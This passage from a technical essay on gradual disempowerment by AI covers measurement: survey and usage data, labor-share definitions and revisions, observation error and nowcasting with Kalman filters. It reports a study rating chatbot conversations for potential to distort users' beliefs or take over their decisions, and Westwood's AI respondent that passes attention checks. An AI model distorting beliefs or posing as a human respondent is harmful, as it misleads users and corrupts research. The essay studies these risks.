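Surveys offer the broadest view of reliance because they cover people who never use AI as well as customers of every AI company. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism and the Pew Research Center, for example, ask people whether they get news from AI chatbots. Surveys in several countries also allow comparisons between places with different rules. However, surveys depend on respondents noticing that they are using AI, which is harder when a search engine puts an AI answer above its links.

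AI companies' own data record behavior directly, but the companies decide what to publish. The headline numbers are also crude. For example, the figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025 counts people who check a recipe the same way as people who get all their political news from it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed look at what happens in the conversations. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study as Anthropic researchers, and their co-author Raymond Douglas also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs about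 reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two risks each reached the severe level in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found these signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider both figures likely underestimates because people seldom return to a chatbot to report a regret.

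The rates are less precise than they look. The model's ratings fell within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, those errors would add 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate of severe conversations. The study also covers only one company's users, and it rates each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person becomes more dependent over several months.

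A single week of data contains no information about a coupling, but Sharma and colleagues also sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise, though a change in who gives feedback might. For instance, as AI makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the sample. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause.

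The researchers tested one possible feedback loop. Users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that trained its AI on user approval might make the problem worse. The researchers had an AI model write 3,600 test conversations designed to invite harmful answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This selection did not make harmful answers much more or less common, which suggests that the feedback is weak at this stage of training, at least for one company's preference model and a set of artificial prompts.

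### What adoption measures show

Most available indicators of reliance measure adoption, but some researchers doubt that this is the right thing to measure. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would see that as a benefit, and programmers would not necessarily have lost control over anything important.

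The post proposes adding evidence about the people involved. Researchers could interview users, ask whether they feel disempowered, or check whether they can still predict what a system will do. They could also send human overseers some AI decisions that ought to be rejected and count how many they approve. A commenter replies that this test would mainly catch the failures its designers expected, and would miss cases where an overseer notices the problem but does nothing, perhaps from fear of liability.

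The findings of Sharma and colleagues support the objection. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, but fewer than 1% of these software conversations had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Total use could therefore grow almost entirely through the kind of use that worries people least.

Whether adoption is a good measure depends on the coupling. For *a*, it may be reasonable, because a programmer who feels fully in control of an AI can still do the work of three colleagues and make them redundant. Relatedly, Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone well before AI systems compete on their own. For *c*, adoption is a poor measure, because political influence over what people believe depends on whether they accept AI answers without checking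 them, which a count of users doesn't measure.

### Chen's eleven predictions

Chen makes the most systematic attempt to connect a model of this kind to data. Each of the paper's eleven predictions has an indicator, a data source and a condition under which the prediction fails.

| Prediction | Data | Fails if | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay stagnates or unemployment rises in AI-exposed white-collar jobs | Public labor statistics, job postings | Those jobs see faster wage growth or lower unemployment than others through 2028 | Usable after allowing for earlier trends |
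| 2. Subscription software firms lose revenue | Company accounts, industry surveys | Revenue retention stays above 110% and per-user pricing persists | Clear number, no end date |
| 3. AI-exposed jobs require more credentials | Commercial data on job postings | Requirements decline | Undecided if requirements stay flat |
| 4. Consumer spending falls mostly among high earners | National accounts, card data | The fall is uniform or mostly among low earners | Untestable unless spending falls |
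| 5. Private loans to software firms go bad | Ratings agencies, regulatory filings | Defaults stay below historical rates and private valuations close to public ones through 2028 | Clear numbers, but private valuations lag |
| 6. Money circulates more slowly while GDP grows | Public statistics | Circulation holds steady or speeds up | Good data, many other causes |
| 7. AI capability grows faster than a threshold | Benchmarks, adoption surveys | Benchmarks plateau, or under 20% of firms deploy AI through 2028 | Tests an input to the model, not an effect |
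| 8. Prices in AI-exposed sectors fall too little to offset lower wages | Public price and industry data | Prices fall by more than wages | Usable, with a clear condition |
| 9. New kinds of work fail to replace lost work | Public occupational data, job postings | New AI-related work absorbs people at historical rates | Needs a number for the historical rate |
| 10. Payments move from cards to cheaper systems | Card companies, blockchain data | Stablecoins stay below 5% of card volume and card fees hold through 2028 | Clear number, little bearing on the couplings |
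| 11. Borrowers with excellent credit fall behind on mortgages in technology hubs | Credit and housing data | Their delinquency rate is at or below the national average | Usable if it compares changes, not levels |

Predictions 1, 8 and 11 are the most useful, although two of them need revision. If wages in exposed jobs stagnate while unemployment there stays below that of other jobs, the evidence meets both Prediction 1 and its failure condition. Wage growth in those jobs was also slower before generative AI, so the test should be whether the gap has widened. The mortgage prediction has a similar problem, because if technology hubs start with unusually few late payments, delinquency there could double and still be below the national average.

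Prediction 6 has excellent data but can easily come true for reasons unrelated to AI. The speed at which money circulates, measured as GDP divided by the money supply, fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, and changes in the money supply alone can move it. Prediction 10, on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), is precise and already close to its threshold, since stablecoins are at just under 4% of card volume by Chen's own figures. But we would learn little from the result about whether displacement causes further displacement.

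All eleven predictions could come true even if Chen's feedback coefficient β were zero, because AI could hold down wages, reduce spending and strain borrowers through direct displacement. To test β, researchers have to check whether disappointing sales lead firms to automate more. With Chen's value of 0.30, a 5% shortfall in demand, about the size of the fall in consumption in 2007–2009, would lower the labor share by 1.5 percentage points within a year. To look for such an effect, researchers could group firms that use similar technology by whether their sales missed their forecasts, then compare how much labor each group replaced with AI over the following year.

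## Measuring how wrong the indicators are

The analyst has to supply an observation error variance, R, for every indicator. If R is too large, the filter gives good data too little weight, while an R that is too small makes the estimates follow the indicator's errors and understates the uncertainty in those estimates.

Suppose the errors in a forecast of the labor share and in the indicator each have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The correct gain is 0.5, which gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.35. An analyst who believes the indicator is accurate to 0.1 points will get a gain of 0.96. The estimate's true standard deviation is then 0.48, but the filter calculates it as 0.10. The next forecast starts with this understated uncertainty, which affects every coupling the filter estimates from it.

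It helps to separate four kinds of error, because more data cures only some of them:

| Kind of error | Example | Do more observations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A survey happens to reach unusually many AI users | Yes |
| Revision | Fuller payroll records arrive after the first release | Partly, as better figures replace early ones |
| Definitional mismatch | An indicator leaves out the self-employed | No |
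| Persistent bias | Business owners keep relabelling their pay as profit | No, and the bias may drift |

Averaging works well only when the errors are independent. If each quarter's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the errors are independent, the average error over 16 quarters has a standard deviation of 0.075 points. But if nine-tenths of each error carries over into the next quarter, the average's standard deviation is 0.24 points, so averaging 16 quarters reduces the error less than averaging two independent ones would.

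### Two labor shares for one country

In the September release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US labor share for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8%. For the third quarter, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives employee compensation as 49.6% of gross domestic income. Anyone who put these figures side by side would see a fall of 3.2 points in three months. However, the Bureau's own figure for the third quarter is 53.0%, and the gap comes from the definitions:

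| | Bureau's labor share | Compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP | Whole economy |
| Self-employed people | Count as earning employees' hourly pay | Their earnings don't count as compensation |
| Owner-occupied housing | Excluded | Adds income but almost no pay |
| Government and nonprofits | Excluded | Included, and mostly pay |
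| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |

Self-employment income is hard to divide under any definition of the labor share. A plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the fall in the headline measure to the way that measure imputes self-employment income.

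Leaving out the self-employed creates a different problem, because business owners can also cut their taxes by taking pay as profit. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economics blogger econjared reports an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this relabelling explains about a third of the decline in the labor share. The two estimates concern different series and periods, so they can't simply be added.

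Housing matters most in comparisons between countries. Gutiérrez and Piton showed in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020) that many countries' corporate statistics include housing and self-employed people, which the US figures mostly exclude. After they put the series on a common basis, the labor share was fairly stable in most major economies but still fell in the United States. Pooling the unadjusted national series in a filter could therefore make differences in accounting look like differences in couplings.

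Rising depreciation can lower the labor share even when workers and owners divide the remaining income as before. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that the part of output that doesn't go to labor includes depreciation, taxes, interest and rent as well as profit. Suppose output is 100, depreciation is 15 and pay is 53, so workers receive 62% of what is left after depreciation. If depreciation rises to 17 while output and that split stay the same, pay falls to 51.8. A boom in short-lived computer equipment could have this effect without displacing anyone.

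Intangible capital raises a similar issue. US statisticians once treated most spending on software and research as a running cost, but they now treat it as investment. This change adds to measured income, and they credit the addition to capital. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment accounts for the entire decline in the US labor share. Their result depends on crediting all of that income to capital, although some of it may reward the people who did the research.

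These choices affect the level of the labor share more than its recent direction. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that the fall since the pandemic appears under various measures and definitions. Changes within one series therefore give a filter more information than differences between series.

### How much the figures change after publication

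The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises the labor share after publishing it. The table compares three versions of each recent figure. The last column scales the index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) so that the third quarter of 2026 equals 53.0%.

| Quarter | First release | An intermediate version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
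| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | – | 53.0% |

An analyst who compared the first releases would conclude that the labor share rose slightly in the third quarter, but in the November data it fell by about 0.4 points. This is why the Bureau could call 53.0% the lowest figure in the series two months after publishing 52.8%. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, still used the 52.8% figure in a speech a week after the revision.

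Revisions can reverse the direction of a change. In the March data, the labor share was falling at an annual rate of 0.4% in the last quarter of 2025, but in the November data it was rising at about 1.6%. Estimates of pay are one source of such revisions. In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of hourly pay growth for that quarter from 6.3% to 3.7%.

The differences between the first and November versions are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5 points, so a typical revision is about 0.3 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three quarters, all affected by the same annual update of the national accounts. A 0.3-point revision is large compared with most quarterly changes, but the fall over the year to the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.9 points, three times the typical revision.

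### Did AI cause the recent fall?

Even a perfectly measured labor share would be a poor measure of displacement by AI if something else had caused it to fall. The Boston Fed study finds that technological change played some role in the fall since the pandemic, and finds less evidence of a separate increase in firms' market power. But technology includes much more than AI. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, claims more specifically that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs, according to *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

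The timing suggests that AI has played a small part so far, since Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labor market are small and mixed. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon makes a similar argument in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), crediting older automation and cost-cutting.

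Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed, goes further and finds nothing distinctive about the recent decline. The labor share followed a pattern seen in earlier business cycles, and the decline came from falls within industries, not from output moving between them. The second finding is weak evidence against AI as a cause, because AI that replaced accountants and programmers would also lower the labor share within industries. The study's breakdown by industry also stops in 2024, but Barr describes the fall over the past year as particularly steep.

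AI could also lower the labor share without replacing anyone. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that data centers are drawing investment away from construction and manufacturing, which employ more people for the same amount of capital. He expects this to slow wage growth. The three-variable model leaves out this effect, so a filter could overestimate *a*, the coupling from reliance on AI to displacement.

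A sensible observation operator would therefore split the labor share into a part that responds to displacement by AI and a separate trend for everything else. The trend needs its own process noise, because the effects of recessions and market power will not follow a straight line. Without it, the filter would attribute to AI a decline that began in 2001.

### Surveys of AI use

Measures of AI use differ far more than measures of the labor share. Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a table of officials' remarks, lists AI use at 79% among large firms in 2025 and 45% among workers, up from 30% about six months earlier. Yet Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

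All of these findings can be true. In an economy with one firm of 910 employees and nine firms of ten employees each, if only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. If a third of the large firm's staff use it, about 30% of all workers do. The most relevant measure for the coupling from reliance to displacement is probably how people use AI in their jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of this.

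Rewording a survey question can change the result more than a year of real change does. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing could now answer yes. The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to about 17%. The survey's very large sample keeps its sampling error small, but sampling error doesn't measure the effect of a change in wording.

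AI can also answer the surveys. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated answers. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 AI-generated responses would have changed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough because the races were close. Westwood showed that such contamination is possible and cheap, but he did not measure how common it is.

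In surveys about AI, this error may grow with the quantity they measure. Suppose 40% of people rely on AI for news, but 5% of the responses come from AI systems, which answer yes 90% of the time. The survey will report 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 90% = 42.5%. If AI systems began responding this year, the survey would show a false rise of 2.5 points. Larger online samples would not remove this error, but a comparison group recruited by post and interviewed in person might reveal it.

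### What lobbying disclosures leave out

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies to report their lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The rounding error is trivial for a firm that spends more than $1 million a quarter. The larger errors come from what the law does not cover. An individual generally counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A former official who advises a company on strategy but never contacts the government may therefore not appear in the reports.

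The Act's definition of lobbying also leaves out advertising to the public, grants to research institutes and efforts to influence state legislatures. Companies may instead report under a tax-code definition, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies with identical activities can therefore report different totals, and one company's total can jump when it switches definitions. Adding up the filings of companies and lobbying firms also counts some money twice, because a company's total includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income.

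These omissions mostly bias the data in one direction, so it is wrong to assume that the error averages zero. The disclosed fraction may also change over time. If a company doubles its spending on influence while the fraction it must disclose falls from 50% to 40%, its disclosed spending rises by only 60%. One way to handle this is to use the logarithm of spending and treat the disclosed fraction as a bias that can drift.

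### Putting the errors into the filter

Past vintages (earlier published versions of a series) are the best guide to the size of revisions. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives them for many US series, so an analyst can compare first releases with the figures published a year or more later. The average difference estimates the bias of first releases, and the scatter around it estimates their random error. The filter should use a larger error for a new figure than for one that has been through an annual update. This method can't detect errors that revisions don't correct, such as those caused by a definition that excludes the self-employed.

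Persistent bias needs a place in the model. The standard remedy is to treat it as an extra state, *u*, which the filter estimates along with the others:

yₖ = H(xₖ) + uₖ + εₖ

uₖ = ρuₖ₋₁ + ζₖ

Here ρ is the fraction of the bias that carries over into the next period, and ζ is a random change in the bias. In an invented example, the forecast of the true labor share has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the bias 0.4 and the remaining error 0.3, and all three are independent. The variances are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, which sum to 0.50. If the indicator comes in one point below its forecast, the filter lowers its estimate of the labor share by 0.50 points and its estimate of the bias by 0.32, and treats the remaining 0.18 as noise.

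A single indicator measures only the sum of the true value and a constant bias, so the filter's split between the two depends on the assumed variances. To separate the true value from the bias, the filter needs a second indicator whose errors have different causes.

Two versions of one series don't meet that condition. Averaging two equally good figures halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The simplest rule for revisions is to replace the old figure with the new one, although analysts also have to deal with figures that arrive late. The two labor shares also overlap, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes most of its compensation data from the national accounts, the source of the 49.6% figure. A filter that uses both shares needs an estimate of the correlation between their errors.

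When an indicator's definition changes on a known date, the analyst can add a level shift to the bias, which is a one-time step of unknown size with a wide prior. The first observation under the new definition then provides little information about the state, but the filter can use later changes in the indicator as before. An agency can reduce this loss of information by asking both the old and the new question for a while.

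The 3.2-point gap between the two labor shares shows how much this matters. Suppose all three indices in the three-variable model are known to be 1.00, and each 0.1 rise in displacement lowers the labor share by one point (another invented number). The forecast for next year's displacement is 1.00, with a variance of 0.0025, of which 0.0009 comes from uncertainty about *a* and 0.0016 from process noise. An observation error of 0.3 points adds 0.0009.

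If an analyst enters 52.8% for one year and 49.6% for the next, the innovation is 0.32. The gain for *a* is 0.0009 / 0.0034 = 0.26, so the estimate of *a* rises from 0.10 to 0.185. The growth factor rises from 1.00 to 1.02, and with independent priors the chance that the loop reinforces itself rises from 43% to about 85%. A change of definition causes all of these increases. If the model included a level shift whose prior has a standard deviation of three points, the estimate of *a* would rise only to 0.103.

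A routine check would probably catch this mistake, since the innovation is more than five times its expected size. A change of definition that shifted the indicator by one point would be harder to catch, because its innovation would be only 1.7 times the expected size. It would still raise *a* to 0.126, almost one standard deviation of the prior.

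## Combining data released at different times

Even an accurate indicator may be months out of date. On a given day, an analyst may have last month's business survey, a labor share for the quarter before last and a public survey from the previous winter. Economists face the same problem when they estimate current GDP. The first official estimate for the US comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area's takes two to three weeks longer. Economists call the task **nowcasting**, which *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) defines as predicting the present, the very near future and the very recent past.

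In a table with one column per indicator and one row per month, the columns end at different rows, which economists call the "ragged edge". The simplest remedy is to end the table at the last month with an entry in every column, but that discards the newest data. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents a method that keeps this data and applies it to about 200 US series that arrive in 35 separate releases each month.

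### A few factors behind many series

Giannone and colleagues used a **dynamic factor model**, which assumes that a few unobserved common factors drive most of the movement in many series. With one factor, the equations are

xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here xᵢₜ is series i in month t, μᵢ is its average, and fₜ is the common factor. The loading λᵢ sets how strongly the series moves with the factor, and eᵢₜ is movement specific to that series. In the second equation, each month's factor is a fraction φ of the previous month's plus a random change uₜ. This is the state-space form again, with the factor as the state and the loadings as the observation operator. Two factors were enough for the 200 series.

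The factor links early releases to late ones. A strong business survey raises the estimate of the factor, which raises the forecast of industrial production weeks before the production figure comes out.

Giannone and colleagues handle a missing entry by setting its error variance to infinity. The gain P / (P + R) is then zero, so the filter keeps its forecast, and the forecast's uncertainty grows until the next observation. The Kalman filter needs no other change, and modelers don't have to make up a value for the missing entry.

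### Writing a quarterly figure in monthly terms

A monthly model can treat a quarterly series as a monthly one with two of every three entries missing. The entry that remains describes three months, though, so the observation operator has to combine them. Mariano and Murasawa (2000), in *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*, worked this out for GDP. They took the logarithm of the quarterly figure as the average of the logarithms of three unobserved monthly values. If mₜ is growth in month t, growth from one quarter to the next is then

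⅓mₜ + ⅔mₜ₋₁ + mₜ₋₂ + ⅔mₜ₋₃ + ⅓mₜ₋₄

where t is the last month of the quarter. Growth in five months counts because the average for one quarter is compared with the average for the quarter before. If GDP jumps by 3% in September and is otherwise flat, the third quarter shows growth of 1% and the fourth quarter 2%.

The labor share is a level, so its quarterly figure is roughly the unweighted average of three monthly values, but its changes show the same delay. If the share fell suddenly in September, two-thirds of the fall would appear as a change in the fourth quarter. An analyst who relied on the quarterly dates could conclude that displacement followed a rise in lobbying when the displacement came first.

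### How each release changes the estimate

The nowcasting literature calls the innovation in each release its news. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models*, derived the link between the news and the change in the estimate, including the case of several simultaneous releases:

change in estimate = Σ weightⱼ × (released valueⱼ − forecast valueⱼ)

In one week of September 2025, for example, the New York Fed's nowcast of third-quarter growth rose from 2.08% to 2.10%. Two regional business surveys roughly offset each other and retail sales added a little, according to investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025).

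The weight given to a release depends on its timing as well as its relevance. In US data, Giannone and colleagues found that the largest gain in precision came from a block of releases containing the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, the first to describe the current month. Industrial production measures actual output but added almost nothing, because earlier releases already contained the same information.

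### How accurate are nowcasts?

The New York Fed has run a dynamic factor model since 2016, with a break from September 2021 until 2023. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, reconstructed what the current version would have estimated in the past, using the data vintages available at each date. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) against the first official estimate, in percentage points of annualised growth:

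| Period | Two months before the estimate | One month before | One day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 to 2019 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Late 2020 to early 2023 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, new data steadily improved the nowcast. Afterwards the errors roughly doubled, and the last month of data did not reduce them. In each of the first two quarters of 2022, the final nowcast showed growth while the official estimate showed a contraction.

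The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up, using a factor model only to fill in missing monthly data. Its final nowcasts from 2011 to mid-2025 missed the first official estimate by 0.77 percentage points on average, with a root mean squared error of 1.17. The Atlanta Fed finds no compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters.

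Simple benchmarks are hard to beat. Giannone and colleagues compared their model with a constant-growth forecast over 1995–2004. The model was less accurate during the first month of a quarter and became more accurate only after the employment report in the second month. For later quarters, neither the model nor professional forecasters did better than constant growth. Much of the advantage comes from recessions. In ordinary times, the older New York Fed model was less accurate than the historical average until about a month before the GDP release. These results are discouraging for extending a nowcast of AI's effects several years ahead.

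A linear nowcasting model can produce impossible values when the data leave their usual range, as they did in the spring of 2020. The New York Fed's reconstructed nowcast of second-quarter GDP growth was −2.2% at an annual rate on 3 April, −16.4% two weeks later, and −143.1% after the April employment figures. GDP can't be negative, so an annual rate below −100% is impossible, but a linear model can still predict one. The final nowcast of −36.4% was reasonably close for such an unusual quarter to the first official estimate of −32.9%, but its 68% probability interval had narrowed to 2.8 points, too narrow to cover the 3.5-point error.

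The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight. It includes a special factor for the pandemic, active only from March to September 2020, which nobody could have specified that April. *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%* (Sengezer, 2020) reported that a single week's data in early June raised the estimate from the version then in use by 10 points, to −25.5%. Sudden mass displacement by AI would pose a similar problem for a filter tuned on stable years.

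Large errors have continued since the pandemic. On 19 February 2026, GDPNow put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 3.0% (Awesome Capital, *Atlanta Fed GDPNow revises Q4 GDP growth down*, 2026). The first official estimate was 1.4%, later revised to 0.5%. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *GDP Forecasts for the First Quarter of 2026* (2026), the models erred mainly by completely missing a fall in government spending.

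### The data missing from late 2025

The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, during that same quarter. The shutdown delayed the release containing the third-quarter labor share from 6 November to 8 January, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*. Interviewers did not conduct the October household survey, which provides the unemployment rate, and the Bureau decided not to collect the answers later, so those data are permanently missing. Fortune (2025) reported that when Federal Reserve officials met on 9–10 December, their last full reading of hiring and unemployment was for September.

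The gap also made the next observation less precise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the November response rate fell to a record low of 64.0%, and the weighting, which normally uses the previous month's answers, had to use September's. Together, these raised the standard error of the unemployment rate by about 10%. A filter should therefore skip October and give November an error variance about a fifth larger than usual.

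Forecasters could still estimate the missing figure. The Chicago Fed combines timely data, such as unemployment insurance claims and Google searches, with past household surveys. In late October it estimated that month's unemployment rate at 4.35%, up 0.03 points from August. MNI's *US LABOR MARKET* noted that the model's uncertainty was greater than usual and would keep growing. The shutdown had furloughed as many as 750,000 federal workers, enough to raise the unemployment rate by up to 0.4 points. According to Kitco's *US unemployment rate rounds up to 4.4% in October, Chicago Fed estimates* (2025), the Chicago Fed warned that its estimate would probably capture only part of this effect. The estimate could therefore have missed an effect more than ten times as large as the change it showed, and no survey will ever show how much it missed.

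Skipping a missing entry is safe only if the reason for the gap is unrelated to the missing value. Here the same event stopped the survey and put people out of work. Indicators of AI's effects could have the same problem, for instance if a company stopped publishing usage data because the numbers had become embarrassing.

A flat nowcast can also mislead because an unchanged number may mean either that new data confirmed the forecast or that few new data arrived. In the third week of the shutdown, for example, the New York Fed's third-quarter estimate stayed at 2.34% (Newsquawk, *NY Fed GDP Nowcast Q3 25*, 2025). A published nowcast should therefore always show its uncertainty.

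### A release calendar for the three-variable model

The calendar and observation errors below are invented. To keep the example simple, we assume that firms report in the business survey how much work AI has taken over from staff, and that no indicator has a persistent bias.

| Indicator | State it observes | Publication | Latest period covered on 15 January | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
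| Labor share | Displacement | Early February, May, August and November | July–September | 0.03 |
| Business survey | Displacement | Early in the following month | December | 0.08 |
| Lobbying filings | Influence | 20 January, April, July and October | July–September | 0.06 |
| Survey of information use | Reliance | 15 June, from interviews in February | Last February | 0.03 |

Process noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 a year adds a variance of 0.0016 / 12, or about 0.00013, each month. Over these short intervals, fading and the couplings matter little, so the calculation treats each index separately and as constant apart from this noise. It also treats a quarterly figure as a reading of the middle month. After several years of such data, the filter's uncertainty about the current state would be:

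| State | Standard deviation on 15 January | On 15 February | On 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Influence | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Reliance | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

Displacement is the least uncertain of the three throughout the year, because a monthly indicator fills the gaps between labor share releases. The January estimate of reliance depends mostly on the model. The last interviews left a variance of 0.00064, and eleven months of process noise have since added 0.00147, about 70% of the total. The standard deviation of reliance peaks at 0.053 just before the June release. If all three couplings were 0.12, reliance would grow by about 0.02 a year, so the uncertainty about its current level would exceed two years of growth.

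The lobbying filings arrive on 20 January with a gain of 0.28, so if they come in 0.10 above the forecast, the estimate of influence in the fourth quarter rises by 0.028. The gain also depends on the order of releases. The January business survey has a gain of 0.11 if it comes out just before the fourth-quarter labor share and 0.085 if just after.

If the business survey continued, a nine-week delay in releasing the third-quarter labor share, like the one in 2025, would raise the standard deviation of displacement on 15 December only from 0.027 to 0.030. But if a federal agency ran the survey, a government shutdown could easily stop both the survey and the labor share release.

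### Why a nowcast does not identify the couplings

A nowcast relies on correlations, so the weight it gives a data series doesn't measure that series' effect on the outcome. The Philadelphia survey changes the estimate of GDP, for example, but doesn't make the economy grow. Similarly, lobbying filings might help to nowcast displacement only because better AI models increase both. If a legislature then capped lobbying, displacement would continue as before, but a nowcast based on the old correlation would fall.

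The factors themselves are partly a matter of choice. As *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) points out, the data can't determine both the factors and their loadings without further restrictions. With one factor, doubling the factor and halving every loading gives identical forecasts. With several, the choice changes what appears to cause what. Suppose that displacement raises influence with a coupling of 0.10, that influence has no effect on displacement, and that a tenth of each fades every year:

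E′ = 0.9E

P′ = 0.9P + 0.10E

An analyst could instead use the sum S = E + P and the difference D = E − P as the two factors. The same system then becomes

S′ = 0.95S + 0.05D

D′ = 0.85D − 0.05S

Now each factor affects the other. With the loadings adjusted to match, both versions forecast every indicator equally well, so more data on the indicators can't distinguish them. Almuzara and colleagues choose between such versions by adding restrictions, for instance by letting their labor factor affect only labor market series. The three-variable model similarly assigns each indicator to one state, which gives the states a meaning but doesn't rule out a common cause.

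The couplings differ between the two versions, but the growth factor is the same (0.9 in this example). In principle, an analyst could therefore estimate how fast disturbances grow without knowing any single coupling. But steady improvement in AI that raised all the indicators could produce the same estimate without a feedback loop, and a government could not tell from the estimate which link to weaken.

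## Updating states and couplings together with an ensemble Kalman filter

A nowcast estimates the current state and takes the relations between the indicators as given. To estimate a coupling as well, the analyst can add it to the list of unknowns and let a filter update everything at once. The usual tool is the **ensemble Kalman filter**, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994. It represents uncertainty with a set of model runs, the ensemble, instead of tracking variances by formula. Moldovan, Lehnasch and colleagues (2020), in *A multigrid/ensemble Kalman filter strategy for assimilation of unsteady flows*, describe the standard version, which repeats these steps for each observation:

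1. Draw N members from the prior. Each is one guess at the state.
2. Run every member forward through the model, with its own random draw of process noise.
3. Compute the variance of the forecasts across the members, and the covariance between each unknown and the forecast of the indicator.
4. Give each member its own copy of the observation, with a random error added.
5. Move each member towards its copy by the gain times the difference.

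The covariance in step 3 measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For quantities u and v it is

Cov(u, v) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / (N − 1)

where ū and v̄ are the averages over the members.

Step 4 adds noise to good data because the members would otherwise end up too close together. In the first displacement example, the gain was 0.5 and the variance fell from 0.0025 to 0.00125. If all members moved halfway towards the same number, their variance would fall to 0.000625, which is half the correct value. The random errors add the other half.

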